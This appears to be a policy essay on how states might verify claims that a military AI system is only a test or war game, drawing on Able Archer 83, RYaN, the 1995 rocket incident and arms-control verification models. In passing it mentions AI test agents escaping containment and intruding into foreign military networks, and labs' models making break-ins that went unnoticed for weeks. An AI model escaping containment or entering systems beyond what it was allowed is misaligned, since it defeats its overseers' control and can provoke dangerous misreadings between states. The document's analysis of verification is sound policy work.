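Section T did not specify who would verify compliance or how. Unlike many other parts of the agreement, it did not mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to a Reuters report carried in VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*. Russia concluded that the agency had no authority over the section, and its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the subject was outside the agency's competence, according to Iran News Daily's *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*. Western governments and the agency disagreed.

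In September 2017 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, asked the parties to the Iran nuclear deal to clarify Section T (Murphy 2017, *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*). "Our tools are limited," he said. Other parts of the deal required Iran to declare its activities or give inspectors access, but he saw no such commitment in Section T.

Jarrett Blanc, in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017), thought critics were exaggerating the problem. He reports that the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its existing powers. Inspectors could demand access to any site, military or civilian, if they had grounds for suspicion. The agency reportedly also wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment as a baseline, and wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for suspect equipment. Blanc doubted that either would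 help much, because Iran's declaration would probably be incomplete and a precise list might in effect permit work just below its thresholds.

His argument is persuasive for explosives equipment, which inspectors can visit and examine, but weaker for a computer model. An engineer could run a model on an ordinary machine and delete it before inspectors arrived, and the inspectors would need a tip to know where to look.

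Blanc noted that nobody had credibly accused Iran of doing the forbidden work. The dispute over verification still damaged the agreement. By 3 October 2017, senior Trump administration officials were citing problems with Section T among their claims of Iranian non-compliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). David Albright, a former weapons inspector quoted in The Tower, argued that verification of the whole deal would be incomplete if nobody verified this section. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, for reasons that went far beyond Section T.

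The section did have one strength that an assurance about military AI lacks. Iran could not do the banned work for any purpose without the parties' approval, so any sign of it would be a breach. Brookings considers this very useful when confronting a government, since the two sides need not argue about intent. If inspectors found the virtual commander on a Chinese military computer, they would have to argue about intent, because China would be entitled to have it.

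### What would make the difference visible

A state that wanted outsiders to be able to tell its war-gaming system from an operational one could start by deploying the two separately, as happened with missiles and space rockets. It could give the war-gaming system its own site, machines and staff, with no staff member also working on operational planning. An officer who moved between war-gaming and planning would then stand out. However, the superpowers had military reasons to put missiles into silos, while an army that separates its war-gamers from its planners loses much of the benefit of war games. Separation would also not reveal a copy of the program running elsewhere.

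It would also help if test systems took longer to convert to operational use. A system built around fictional countries and forces would need new data, retraining and trials before it could plan a real campaign. That might take weeks and involve people whose movements or messages a rival could notice. Observers would still need evidence that the countries were fictional, and signed records from the system's chips could help provide it.

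Better containment of tests would make an intrusion easier to interpret, but the owner of a test that did escape would find it harder to convince anyone that it was an accident. Suppose that out of 100 intrusions by foreign AI agents, 80 are deliberate and 20 are escaped tests. If laboratories prevent nine-tenths of the escapes, only two accidents remain for every 80 deliberate intrusions. A government that assumes an intrusion is deliberate will then be right about 98 per cent of the time, up from 80 per cent, and will raise far fewer false alarms.

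That owner's best chance would be to report the escape within hours, through an incident channel if one exists, and to give details before the other government says what it knows. An attacker could prepare a similar story in advance, but would have to reveal a real operation to use it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies such as AI, states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. Two governments could agree that no AI system, on trial or in service, may enter the other's military networks. The victim of a breach could then object without first working out its purpose, though only after the breach had happened. This rule would suit agents that act on other people's computers, but it would not help with the virtual commander, whose advice could be used in a real war plan without any behaviour that a foreigner could observe.

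## Have tests and exercises been mistaken for attacks?

There seems to be no public case of a state escalating because it disbelieved a rival's claim to be only simulating or testing an AI system. But if outsiders can seldom tell a test from operational use, a government ought to mistake one for the other sooner or later. The lack of public cases is not very reassuring, because armed forces have had such systems for only a few years and governments keep their alarms secret for much longer. An American report on the most famous scare over an exercise stayed classified for 25 years. The false report about a Chinese ship nearly caused a clash in 2026, but it is not an example of a disbelieved assurance because nobody had given one.

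The best available evidence therefore comes from older exercises and tests. Some were harmless but alarmed a rival. In other cases, a state said it was only holding an exercise and then attacked.

### What NATO rehearsed in November 1983

Able Archer 83 was the 1983 round of an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters from Turkey to England practised authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Staff simulated a war mostly by exchanging messages, and few troops took part, but many of the people involved would have had the same jobs in a real war.

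The historian Simon Miles describes the exercise's script in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In the script, fighting in the Middle East spreads to Europe, and the Soviet army enters West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on East European cities and, when these do not stop the advance, launches an all-out attack.

That year, NATO changed the format of its nuclear messages and pretended to move its forces through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years they had been on full alert from the start. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that the wider series of exercises included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights that kept radio silence. Some participants mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes". A few American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

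The White House also tried to signal that the exercise was only a rehearsal by keeping President Ronald Reagan, Vice President George H. W. Bush and the heads of the armed services out of it, according to Miles.

### What Soviet forces did

Much of the evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of intelligence for US air forces in Europe in 1983. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, an appendix to its official history of the period, reproduces his 1989 memorandum. On the evening of 2 November 1983, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off a jamming device because of a weight problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons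 it had never carried before.

Perroots saw the first report on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence was insufficient. A second report, dated 2 December, showed that Soviet air units in Poland had also gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

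The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the president on intelligence, reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews for *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). It reports that helicopters carried Soviet nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The air force flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

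American analysts reviewed much of this in 1984 and concluded that Moscow did not expect an attack, because it had alerted only selected air units. The board thought they were too confident. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but said it could not tell how deeply. It noted that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps to be taken secretly. They might have been preparing to strike first, or wanted to be able to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared.

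The dates of the exercise are disputed. A British report gives 2 to 11 November, Perroots remembered a start on 3 November, and the board gives 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter first published in *Survival*, cites a US Air Force report to dispute the longer dates. If the exercise began on 7 November, Soviet commanders armed their aircraft five days before it started, so they were responding to what they expected rather than to anything they had seen NATO do in it.

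Whatever the Soviet motive, the episode did not escalate into alerts and counter-alerts, because the Americans did not respond. The board credits the officers' instinct, since they had no guidance on what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean.

### RYaN and its computer model

The board thought that a Soviet intelligence programme had added to Moscow's fears. Through RYaN, named from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", the KGB tried to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated East German files about the programme. The KGB launched it secretly in May 1981, and its officers abroad were to watch for signs such as unusual stocks in blood banks. By 1986 the catalogue contained 292 indicators, including large military exercises and activity in the White House car park.

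KGB officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters, which had requested these reports, was alarmed by them and asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this a vicious circle.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. According to the board, it combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic data points, and about 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The American score was fixed at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It did not know how far they relied on the results, and it found no link between the model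 and any war plan.

A score of this kind could not show whether Able Archer was a cover for an attack, because it measured the balance of power, not what NATO forces were doing that week. But it could have affected how people interpreted the exercise, since an officer who believed his country was becoming dangerously weak would have had more reason to read an ambiguous radio message as a sign of attack.

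Miles doubts that RYaN had even this much influence in 1983. He describes it as an unfinished KGB research project. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought the project was a waste of time.

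This is hard to reconcile with the board's account, in which the model had been running since 1979 and the Soviet leadership received monthly reports from it. The accounts may differ partly because people used one name for several activities. By February 1983 the KGB had sent its London office a list of things to watch for, so some collection was under way even if the system for analysing the information was not ready.

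### Was there a war scare?

Miles believes that Soviet leaders never took Able Archer for a possible attack. He relies mainly on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, which earlier writers had used little. In a report written before the exercise, the East German military described the script and explained that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Czechoslovak report written afterwards covered the exercise in barely more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war, and Soviet listeners monitored the network that would have carried a real order to use nuclear weapons.

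Soviet leaders' behaviour also suggests that they did not mistake Able Archer for an attack. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention.

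Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script reached the use of nuclear weapons. If commanders had feared that the exercise was hiding a nuclear strike, this would have been the worst moment to relax. The argument is strong if the date is right, but the board reports that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by the 11th.

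Miles also cites the night of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning as false, and the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgement. Miles thinks commanders who expected an attack would have questioned it. That is reasonable, but one night's decision by a few officers is limited evidence of what others believed six weeks later.

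Some Soviet evidence supports the other side. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtains classified documents, quotes a confidential Soviet military article from February 1984, in which a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been so large and realistic that it was hard to distinguish training from preparations for aggression. But he was describing the whole year's exercises, and he may have been repeating the official line, since he began by quoting the defence minister.

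The dispute turns on a small number of documents, and several of the most important are missing or censored:

- **The KGB telegram.** Gordievsky recalled an urgent message on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found a copy in the archives.
- **American intercepts.** These are the main evidence for the air alert, but most of them remain secret.
- **RYaN reports from November 1983.** None is available. A later report, on Able Archer 87, calmly described the exercise as a simulation.
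- **Perroots's memorandum.** The State Department published it in 2021 and has since removed it, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix, from the official history. The National Security Archive has posted copies.

Miles is right that many accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky. But Perroots points out that Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert, so the alert is separate evidence that at least some Soviet commanders were uneasy. Miles accepts that some units took precautions but regards them as a normal response to a large exercise.

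The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Air force commanders may have armed their aircraft as a precaution while political leaders paid little attention. No available document proves that those leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. The precautions were still dangerous, because a different American general might have responded to them.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

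On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than the rockets that usually flew from there. Its early flight looked to Russian radar crews like that of a missile launched from an American submarine.

Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the launch through diplomatic channels weeks earlier. Nobody in Moscow passed the notice to the radar crews, so they reported an unidentified launch, and the warning went up the chain of command.

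Accounts of what happened next differ. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used, for the first time, the "nuclear briefcase" that connects the president to his commanders. In the more frightening version, he and his advisers had only a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before it became clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Sceptics reply that the warning system worked as designed, and that an active briefcase does not mean anyone was close to ordering a strike. Some suspect that Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, exaggerated his role to look in control.

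It is difficult to choose between these versions without Russian records of the conversation. In both, the alarm ended within minutes and Russia launched nothing. Russia's relations with the West were much better than Soviet relations had been in 1983, so its leaders had less reason to believe an attack had begun.

The radar crews never received the notice, so they had no chance to believe or disbelieve it. The incident is therefore poor evidence that states reject true assurances.

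### When an exercise hid an attack

Distrust can also protect a government from the opposite mistake of treating preparations for an attack as an exercise. In June 1968, Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia for an exercise while Moscow was pressing the country's leaders to abandon their political reforms. Soviet units were slow to leave, and further manoeuvres near the borders kept large forces close by during the summer. On the night of 20 August, these forces invaded. Miles cites the invasion as an example of the Soviet habit of using exercises as cover.

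Czechoslovak leaders knew they were in trouble, but the manoeuvres could still have been a bluff. Greater suspicion might not have saved them. They had no realistic chance of defeating the invaders and told their army not to resist.

Israel suffered clearer harm in 1973. Egypt had held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and that spring Israel had raised its readiness, at considerable expense, for an attack that did not come. When Egyptian forces gathered again in the autumn, Egypt called this another exercise and announced that it was releasing some reservists. Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely. Israel ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, though nobody knows how many an earlier mobilisation would have saved.

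The Israelis had their own reasons to believe Egypt. Their analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles, and the exercise seemed to explain the presence of troops that might otherwise have changed their minds. The false alarm in the spring had also made those who doubted an attack was coming seem right.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the assurances were more explicit. Russian officials repeatedly denied planning to attack. On 15 February the defence ministry announced that some units near Ukraine had finished their exercises and were returning to base. The joint exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian government said the exercise would continue, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

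The United States had disbelieved the Russian statements and said so publicly, partly on the basis of secret intelligence that it released. Several European governments doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. Ukraine's leaders also played down the danger in public and ordered general mobilisation only after the attack began, although the armed forces moved some aircraft and air defences in time to protect them.

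These cases help explain why Soviet officers might have distrusted Able Archer. The board found that when Warsaw Pact forces practised against a surprise NATO attack, they always imagined it starting from a large training exercise. Soviet planners knew from 1968 how well such an attack could work. A government that has considered secretly moving its own AI from war games to real operations may also be quick to suspect a rival of doing so.

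### Comparing false alarms with false assurances

| Case | Relations beforehand | Notice or assurance | Visible preparations | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Allies in an open political dispute | Troops were said to be on exercise | Large forces in and near the country | No preparation to resist | Invasion |
| Egypt and Israel, 1973 | Hostile | Exercise and release of reservists | Troops massing at the canal | Late mobilisation | Surprise attack |
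| Able Archer, 1983 | Very hostile | Annual exercise with a script known to East German spies | Airlift, alert messages, dummy warheads | Soviet air alert, no American counter-alert | Alert ended by 11 November |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Fairly good | True notice that did not reach radar crews | A single fast-climbing rocket | Warning reached the president | Alarm ended within minutes |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Hostile, with fighting since 2014 | Exercise and denials of any planned attack | Troops visible in satellite images | Public American warnings, late Ukrainian mobilisation | Invasion |

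In these cases, states could not reliably tell harmless activities from attacks by assurances alone, and other kinds of evidence were more useful. The East Germans had NATO's script and a spy in its headquarters. In January 2022, American officials reported that Russia had sent blood supplies to its troops near Ukraine, which an army would have little need for in an exercise. The KGB's list had included blood stocks 39 years earlier, so at least some of the programme's indicators were reasonable.

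Past relations were a poor guide to whether an attack was coming. Hostility made both sides suspicious in 1983, when no attack was coming, but it did not make Israel suspicious enough before it was attacked in 1973.

The board recommended that analysts weigh the two kinds of mistake by estimating how likely each plausible explanation of a rival's behaviour is, and how much harm would follow if their own government wrongly rejected it. In 1984 they might reasonably have thought that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. But if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, a provocative exercise could have helped to start a war.

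Guarding against the most dangerous explanation of an adversary's activity does not always mean raising readiness. In 1973, the most dangerous explanation for Israel was that Egypt was about to attack, so mobilising was the sensible precaution. In 1983, one of the most dangerous explanations for the Americans was that the Soviets were frightened, and the sensible precaution was to avoid frightening them further.

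This danger changes the result of the earlier alert example, in which a needless alert brought a loss of 10 and being unprepared a loss of 60. If a needless alert also has a 5 per cent chance of provoking a war with a loss of 600, its expected loss rises to 40, and the threshold for going on alert rises from about 14 to 40 per cent. The rival's estimate of 30 per cent would no longer justify an alert. However, a government must judge how nervous the other side is before it can tell which threshold applies.

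A government that doubts an assurance also has options between trusting it and preparing to fight. In early 2022 the United States published its suspicions and withdrew diplomats, but did not send troops to Ukraine. A government that doubted an assurance about AI could likewise ask questions, collect more intelligence or move vulnerable forces before putting its missiles on alert.

### The exercises nobody remembers

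Five famous cases cannot establish how often states make either mistake, because historians write mostly about the dramatic ones. Suppose that of 1,000 exercises, 990 pass quietly, eight cause an unusual alert and two hide an attack. If historians write about both attacks, four of the alerts and one quiet exercise, two of their seven cases will be attacks. Readers might conclude that 29 per cent of exercises hide an attack, when the true figure is 0.2 per cent.

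Miles found that Warsaw Pact observers had watched the 1980 and 1981 Able Archer exercises calmly, but few people would have looked for the observers' reports if the 1983 exercise had not become famous.

False alarms are probably harder to count than false assurances. An attack reveals that the exercise before it was a cover, but a state that is merely alarmed by an exercise may never tell anyone. According to Jones and colleagues, the president's daily intelligence briefing did not mention the Soviet reaction to Able Archer while the exercise was under way. Other exercises may have caused alerts that their organisers never learned about. However, later accounts can also exaggerate an ordinary precaution into a near-war, as Miles thinks happened with Able Archer.

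Planned deceptions can also leave no trace. If a state prepares an attack under cover of an exercise and then decides against it, the exercise will look innocent. Secret assurances that everyone believed and that proved true would be equally invisible.

### How far exercises can stand in for software

These cases are most useful for judging tests on real equipment. Radar crews and satellites can detect a drone trial near a border, or a drill like the Chinese missile brigade's, and observers may misread it. If anything, AI might make such an alarm worse, because observers would also wonder whether the software was controlling the equipment.

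A program that stays in a data centre does not produce a rocket on a radar screen or a row of armed aircraft, so a rival is unlikely to mistake one of its war games for the start of an attack. The more likely danger is that long-standing suspicion about the program will change how the rival interprets other events. If Chinese ships left port during a dispute over Taiwan, an American commander who believed that the virtual commander had planned the operation might expect a faster attack and allow less time for talks.

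Of the five cases, Able Archer is the most like a computer war game, because most of it consisted of messages about imaginary events. Warsaw Pact observers could check it against the script, their spy's reports and the network that would have carried a real nuclear order. A rival would have fewer ways to check an AI system that only advises planners.

In one well-known case, on 9 November 1979, the training material that Lin mentions appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off before officers established that the attack was not real. The Americans could check the screens against radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. A foreign government that saw only the fighters could not have made that check, and might have found it hard to believe that they had taken off because of a training exercise.

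## Can a state prove its claim without exposing its forces?

A state can probably prove some narrow facts about its military AI without exposing much, such as which model ran on a declared machine. Proving that the system has no influence on real operations would take far more access, and in a war a rival could use what it had learned. Access that shows a state is keeping a promise may also reveal its weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies this trade-off as the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

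### The two requirements

Coe and Vaynman model two states, an owner that could arm and a rival that wants to prevent it. In each round, the rival either offers a division of whatever they are disputing or takes action such as going to war or building up its own forces. If the owner accepts the offer, it secretly decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may fail, but if it succeeds, both sides know and the owner can demand more from then on. For a military AI system, arming would mean moving it from the laboratory into operational use.

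Without a deal, the owner keeps trying to arm and the rival may fight to stop it. Both would be better off if the owner stopped trying and the rival gave it better terms in return, but such a deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the rival must be likely enough to detect cheating that the owner would rather keep those terms than cheat. The security requirement is that the rival must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep its side of the deal.

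If satellites, spies and other ordinary intelligence can detect cheating well enough, the owner need not admit inspectors and only the transparency requirement matters. The deal then holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The left side is what the owner risks by cheating. S is the surplus, everything the two sides save by having a deal, and the most the rival can offer as a reward. The owner loses it if arming succeeds, which has probability λ in each round, or if arming fails and intelligence detects the attempt, which has probability τ. The right side is what the owner hopes to gain. G is how much better off it would be armed than caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next round compared with this one.

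Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, so everything in dispute, now and in future, is worth 10. War is worth 7 to the rival and 2 to the owner, or 8 to the owner once it is armed. War before the owner arms therefore wastes 1, which is S, and G is 6. If λ is 0.1 and k is 0.05, the right side is about 0.49, and the condition holds only if τ is at least that high. Intelligence would need roughly an even chance of catching the owner in each round.

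### How likely is intelligence to detect a change in software?

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact. AI software is more like a cyber weapon than a warship. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise finds AI research harder to detect than the activities that past treaties covered.

Nobody appears to have measured τ for military software, but other evidence suggests it is low. When λ is 0.1, arming takes ten rounds on average. If an army needed ten months to make a laboratory system dependable enough for a headquarters, each round would last a month, and foreign intelligence would need about a 49 per cent chance of noticing each month. OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to find some of their models' break-ins, even though they could search their own records. A foreign agency without those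 records would probably do worse, unless it had a well-placed spy.

A state may also change how it uses software too fast for detection to help. With these numbers, if the chance of arming successfully in one round rises above about 18 per cent, even certain detection would not deter the owner. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that rounds are short enough for the rival to react in time. That is reasonable for a missile factory, but an army could connect a finished program to a headquarters overnight. They also assume that everyone learns when arming succeeds, because a stronger state wants to use its strength in bargaining, but a government with a secret planning tool might prefer not to reveal it.

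Secretly using a war game to plan a campaign is worth less than a secret nuclear weapon, but the smaller prize does not necessarily make cheating easier to deter. Suppose arming raised the owner's war value only from 2 to 4. The rival would then tolerate the arming rather than fight, so a deal would save only the cost of arming, about 0.26, and leave little to reward the owner with. Intelligence would still need about a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it.

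### When inspections help the inspector win

If the rival's ordinary intelligence is too weak to verify the claim, the AI's owner has to allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing the rival could use militarily, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors would never need to be certain of catching a violation.

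The difficulty begins when access improves the rival's prospects in a war. A deal with inspections must also satisfy

1 + δW − k + δ[λA + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what war is worth to the rival after its inspectors have been inside, and A is what war is worth to the owner once armed. V is what the owner would get if it expelled the inspectors, tried to arm and failed. In the example, A is 8 and V is 2. Expelling the inspectors and trying to arm is then worth about 2.54 to the owner, so the owner needs at least that much from a deal. That leaves at most about 7.46 of the 10 for the rival, so W can be no higher than that. If inspections make war worth 7.5 to the rival, no division satisfies both sides.

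Even below that limit, useful access reduces the surplus and therefore the reward for honesty. The next table shows how much detection the deal would need if the owner's war value stays at 2.

| Value of war to the rival after inspections | Chance of detection needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 7.0 (inspectors learn nothing useful) | 49% |
| 7.2 | 65% |
| 7.4 | 90% |
| 7.5 | No deal is possible |

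A rise of about 7 per cent in the rival's prospects is enough to rule out every deal. How much a real inspection would reveal depends on which other secrets the owner keeps at the site, and a war-gaming centre may hold many.

The model also supports Green and Long's warning against treating secrecy as an admission of guilt. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that without a deal the owner refuses inspectors even though everyone already knows it is arming. It refuses because it still wants to protect its chances in a war.

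### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

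Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have admitted the inspectors and avoided the war. Their claim about the inspectors is easier to accept than their claim about the war, because Washington already wanted Saddam gone and might not have been satisfied with disarmament.

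Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Aircraft and armies were harder to count, because factories and men could move quickly from civilian to military work. Limits on them would have required inspectors, and Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of help against Germany and might have lost faith in it after learning of the shortages. An army with a disappointing AI system could have the same motive for keeping inspectors out. Beijing, for example, may want to hide that its virtual commander plays badly.

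In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union conceal less but would also make the United States reveal more. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, with inspections that neither government really wanted, and the talks failed. By 1972 both sides could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, and they signed the SALT I agreement without inspections. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could not reliably count the missiles themselves. Governments that wanted to limit military AI might similarly settle for counting data centres.

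The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections. In the first round of talks, the United States had proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, but American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to inspection. The final treaty was narrower and provided for continuous monitoring at the gates of one production plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, inspectors used an X-ray sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without seeing the details of permitted ones.

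Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the armed forces more than weaken them. Even so, Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets later accused the Americans of collecting X-ray images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

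The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons could use spying as an excuse to reject it. The private documents are the best evidence, because public positions were sometimes insincere. American officials occasionally proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse.

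### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines how new technology affects the trade-off. She considers whether a tool works without the other state's consent, whether its user can prove how much it has collected, and whether the tool helps the other state hide things.

Small satellites do well by these tests. They already watch from outside the country, so signing an agreement exposes nothing more to them. A drone permitted to fly over military bases is riskier, because it can leave its agreed route and photograph something else. A human inspector is also hard to control. The host can choose the route and confiscate the notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or find out what they remember.

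Vaynman thinks AI would help states monitor each other from a distance but would make inspections harder to accept. The host could not tell how much the inspector's software might learn from a little data. To reassure the host, the inspecting state would have to reveal how the software worked, which would be risky because its own armed forces might use the same software elsewhere. States can also use AI to fake images and mislead the other side's analysts. Her technical examples date from 2021. Today's models are much better at combining scattered information, so a host now has more reason to worry.

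Daley applies similar reasoning to agreements about AI itself, using the example of a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He warns that proof of compliance also contains secrets. To check the size of a training run, an inspector may need data that also show how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a war. He also warns that better analysis lets a state infer more from such data, including records that it stores now and studies years later with stronger software.

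Daley's third warning is that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal, but nobody knew how easily a cheat could exploit this. Opponents assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed it would be hard, though neither conclusion followed from the science alone.

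Each problem can make the others worse. A state that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. The earlier numbers show how better detection could make a deal fail. Suppose inspectors detect 60 per cent of violations and their access makes war worth 7.1 to the rival. The deal needs 56 per cent detection, so it holds. New analytical software then raises detection to 80 per cent, but it also extracts more military secrets and raises the value of war to 7.4. The deal now needs 90 per cent detection, so it fails.

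No AI agreement has yet gone through this cycle, so Daley's account is plausible but has little direct evidence. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile plant is a counterexample, because this new technology satisfied inspectors while revealing less to them.

### Checks that reveal only a yes or no

An ideal check would answer one agreed question and reveal nothing else. Nuclear scientists have tried to design checks that let an inspector confirm that an object is a warhead, as its owner claims, without learning how to build one. Treaties have made little use of such checks. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), agreements between Washington and Moscow concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads.

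Computers may be better suited than human inspectors to checking a state's claim without exposing its forces. In Lawfare's *AI Verification*, Ben Harack (2026) argues that both sides can examine every byte of a checking program to confirm that it keeps and transmits only what the job requires. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea by inspecting code together and then running it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them revealing its data to the others. But these organisations were cooperating, and Harack warns that the commercial technology behind such demonstrations was not built to withstand an attack by a great power.

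Another option is to re-run the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and report only whether the declaration was correct, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. Agreeing on such a centre could be hard, because a government may regard its most advanced AI code as one of its most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

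Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, avoids the need for computers that both sides trust. Each side repeats the work on its own machines, and they compare the results. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the proposal, describes the steps:

1. A glass splitter in the data centre's fibre-optic cable sends each side an identical copy of the outgoing data, so their electronics never touch.
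2. The rival's device inside the building makes a short fingerprint of each output. The owner checks the fingerprint and passes it to the rival's government.
3. The rival picks some of the outputs to audit, and the owner supplies the data needed to repeat that work in a sealed room.
4. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The design is still a proposal, and many parts need more work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system to repeat declared work.

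In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a good yes-or-no check raises the chance of detection while leaving the rival's war value at 7. Suppose ordinary intelligence catches 20 per cent of violations and the check catches 60 per cent of the rest. Together they catch 68 per cent, which is above the 49 per cent the deal requires. But this applies only to violations on machines the check covers. If the owner runs a copy of the model on a hidden computer, detection stays at 20 per cent and the deal fails.

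### What both sides would have to trust

The owner has to trust that no information leaks from the sealed room, and the rival has to trust that nobody has tampered with its equipment in the owner's building. A neutral organisation could run the checks instead, but Coe and Vaynman note that each side may doubt its impartiality or fear that the other has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

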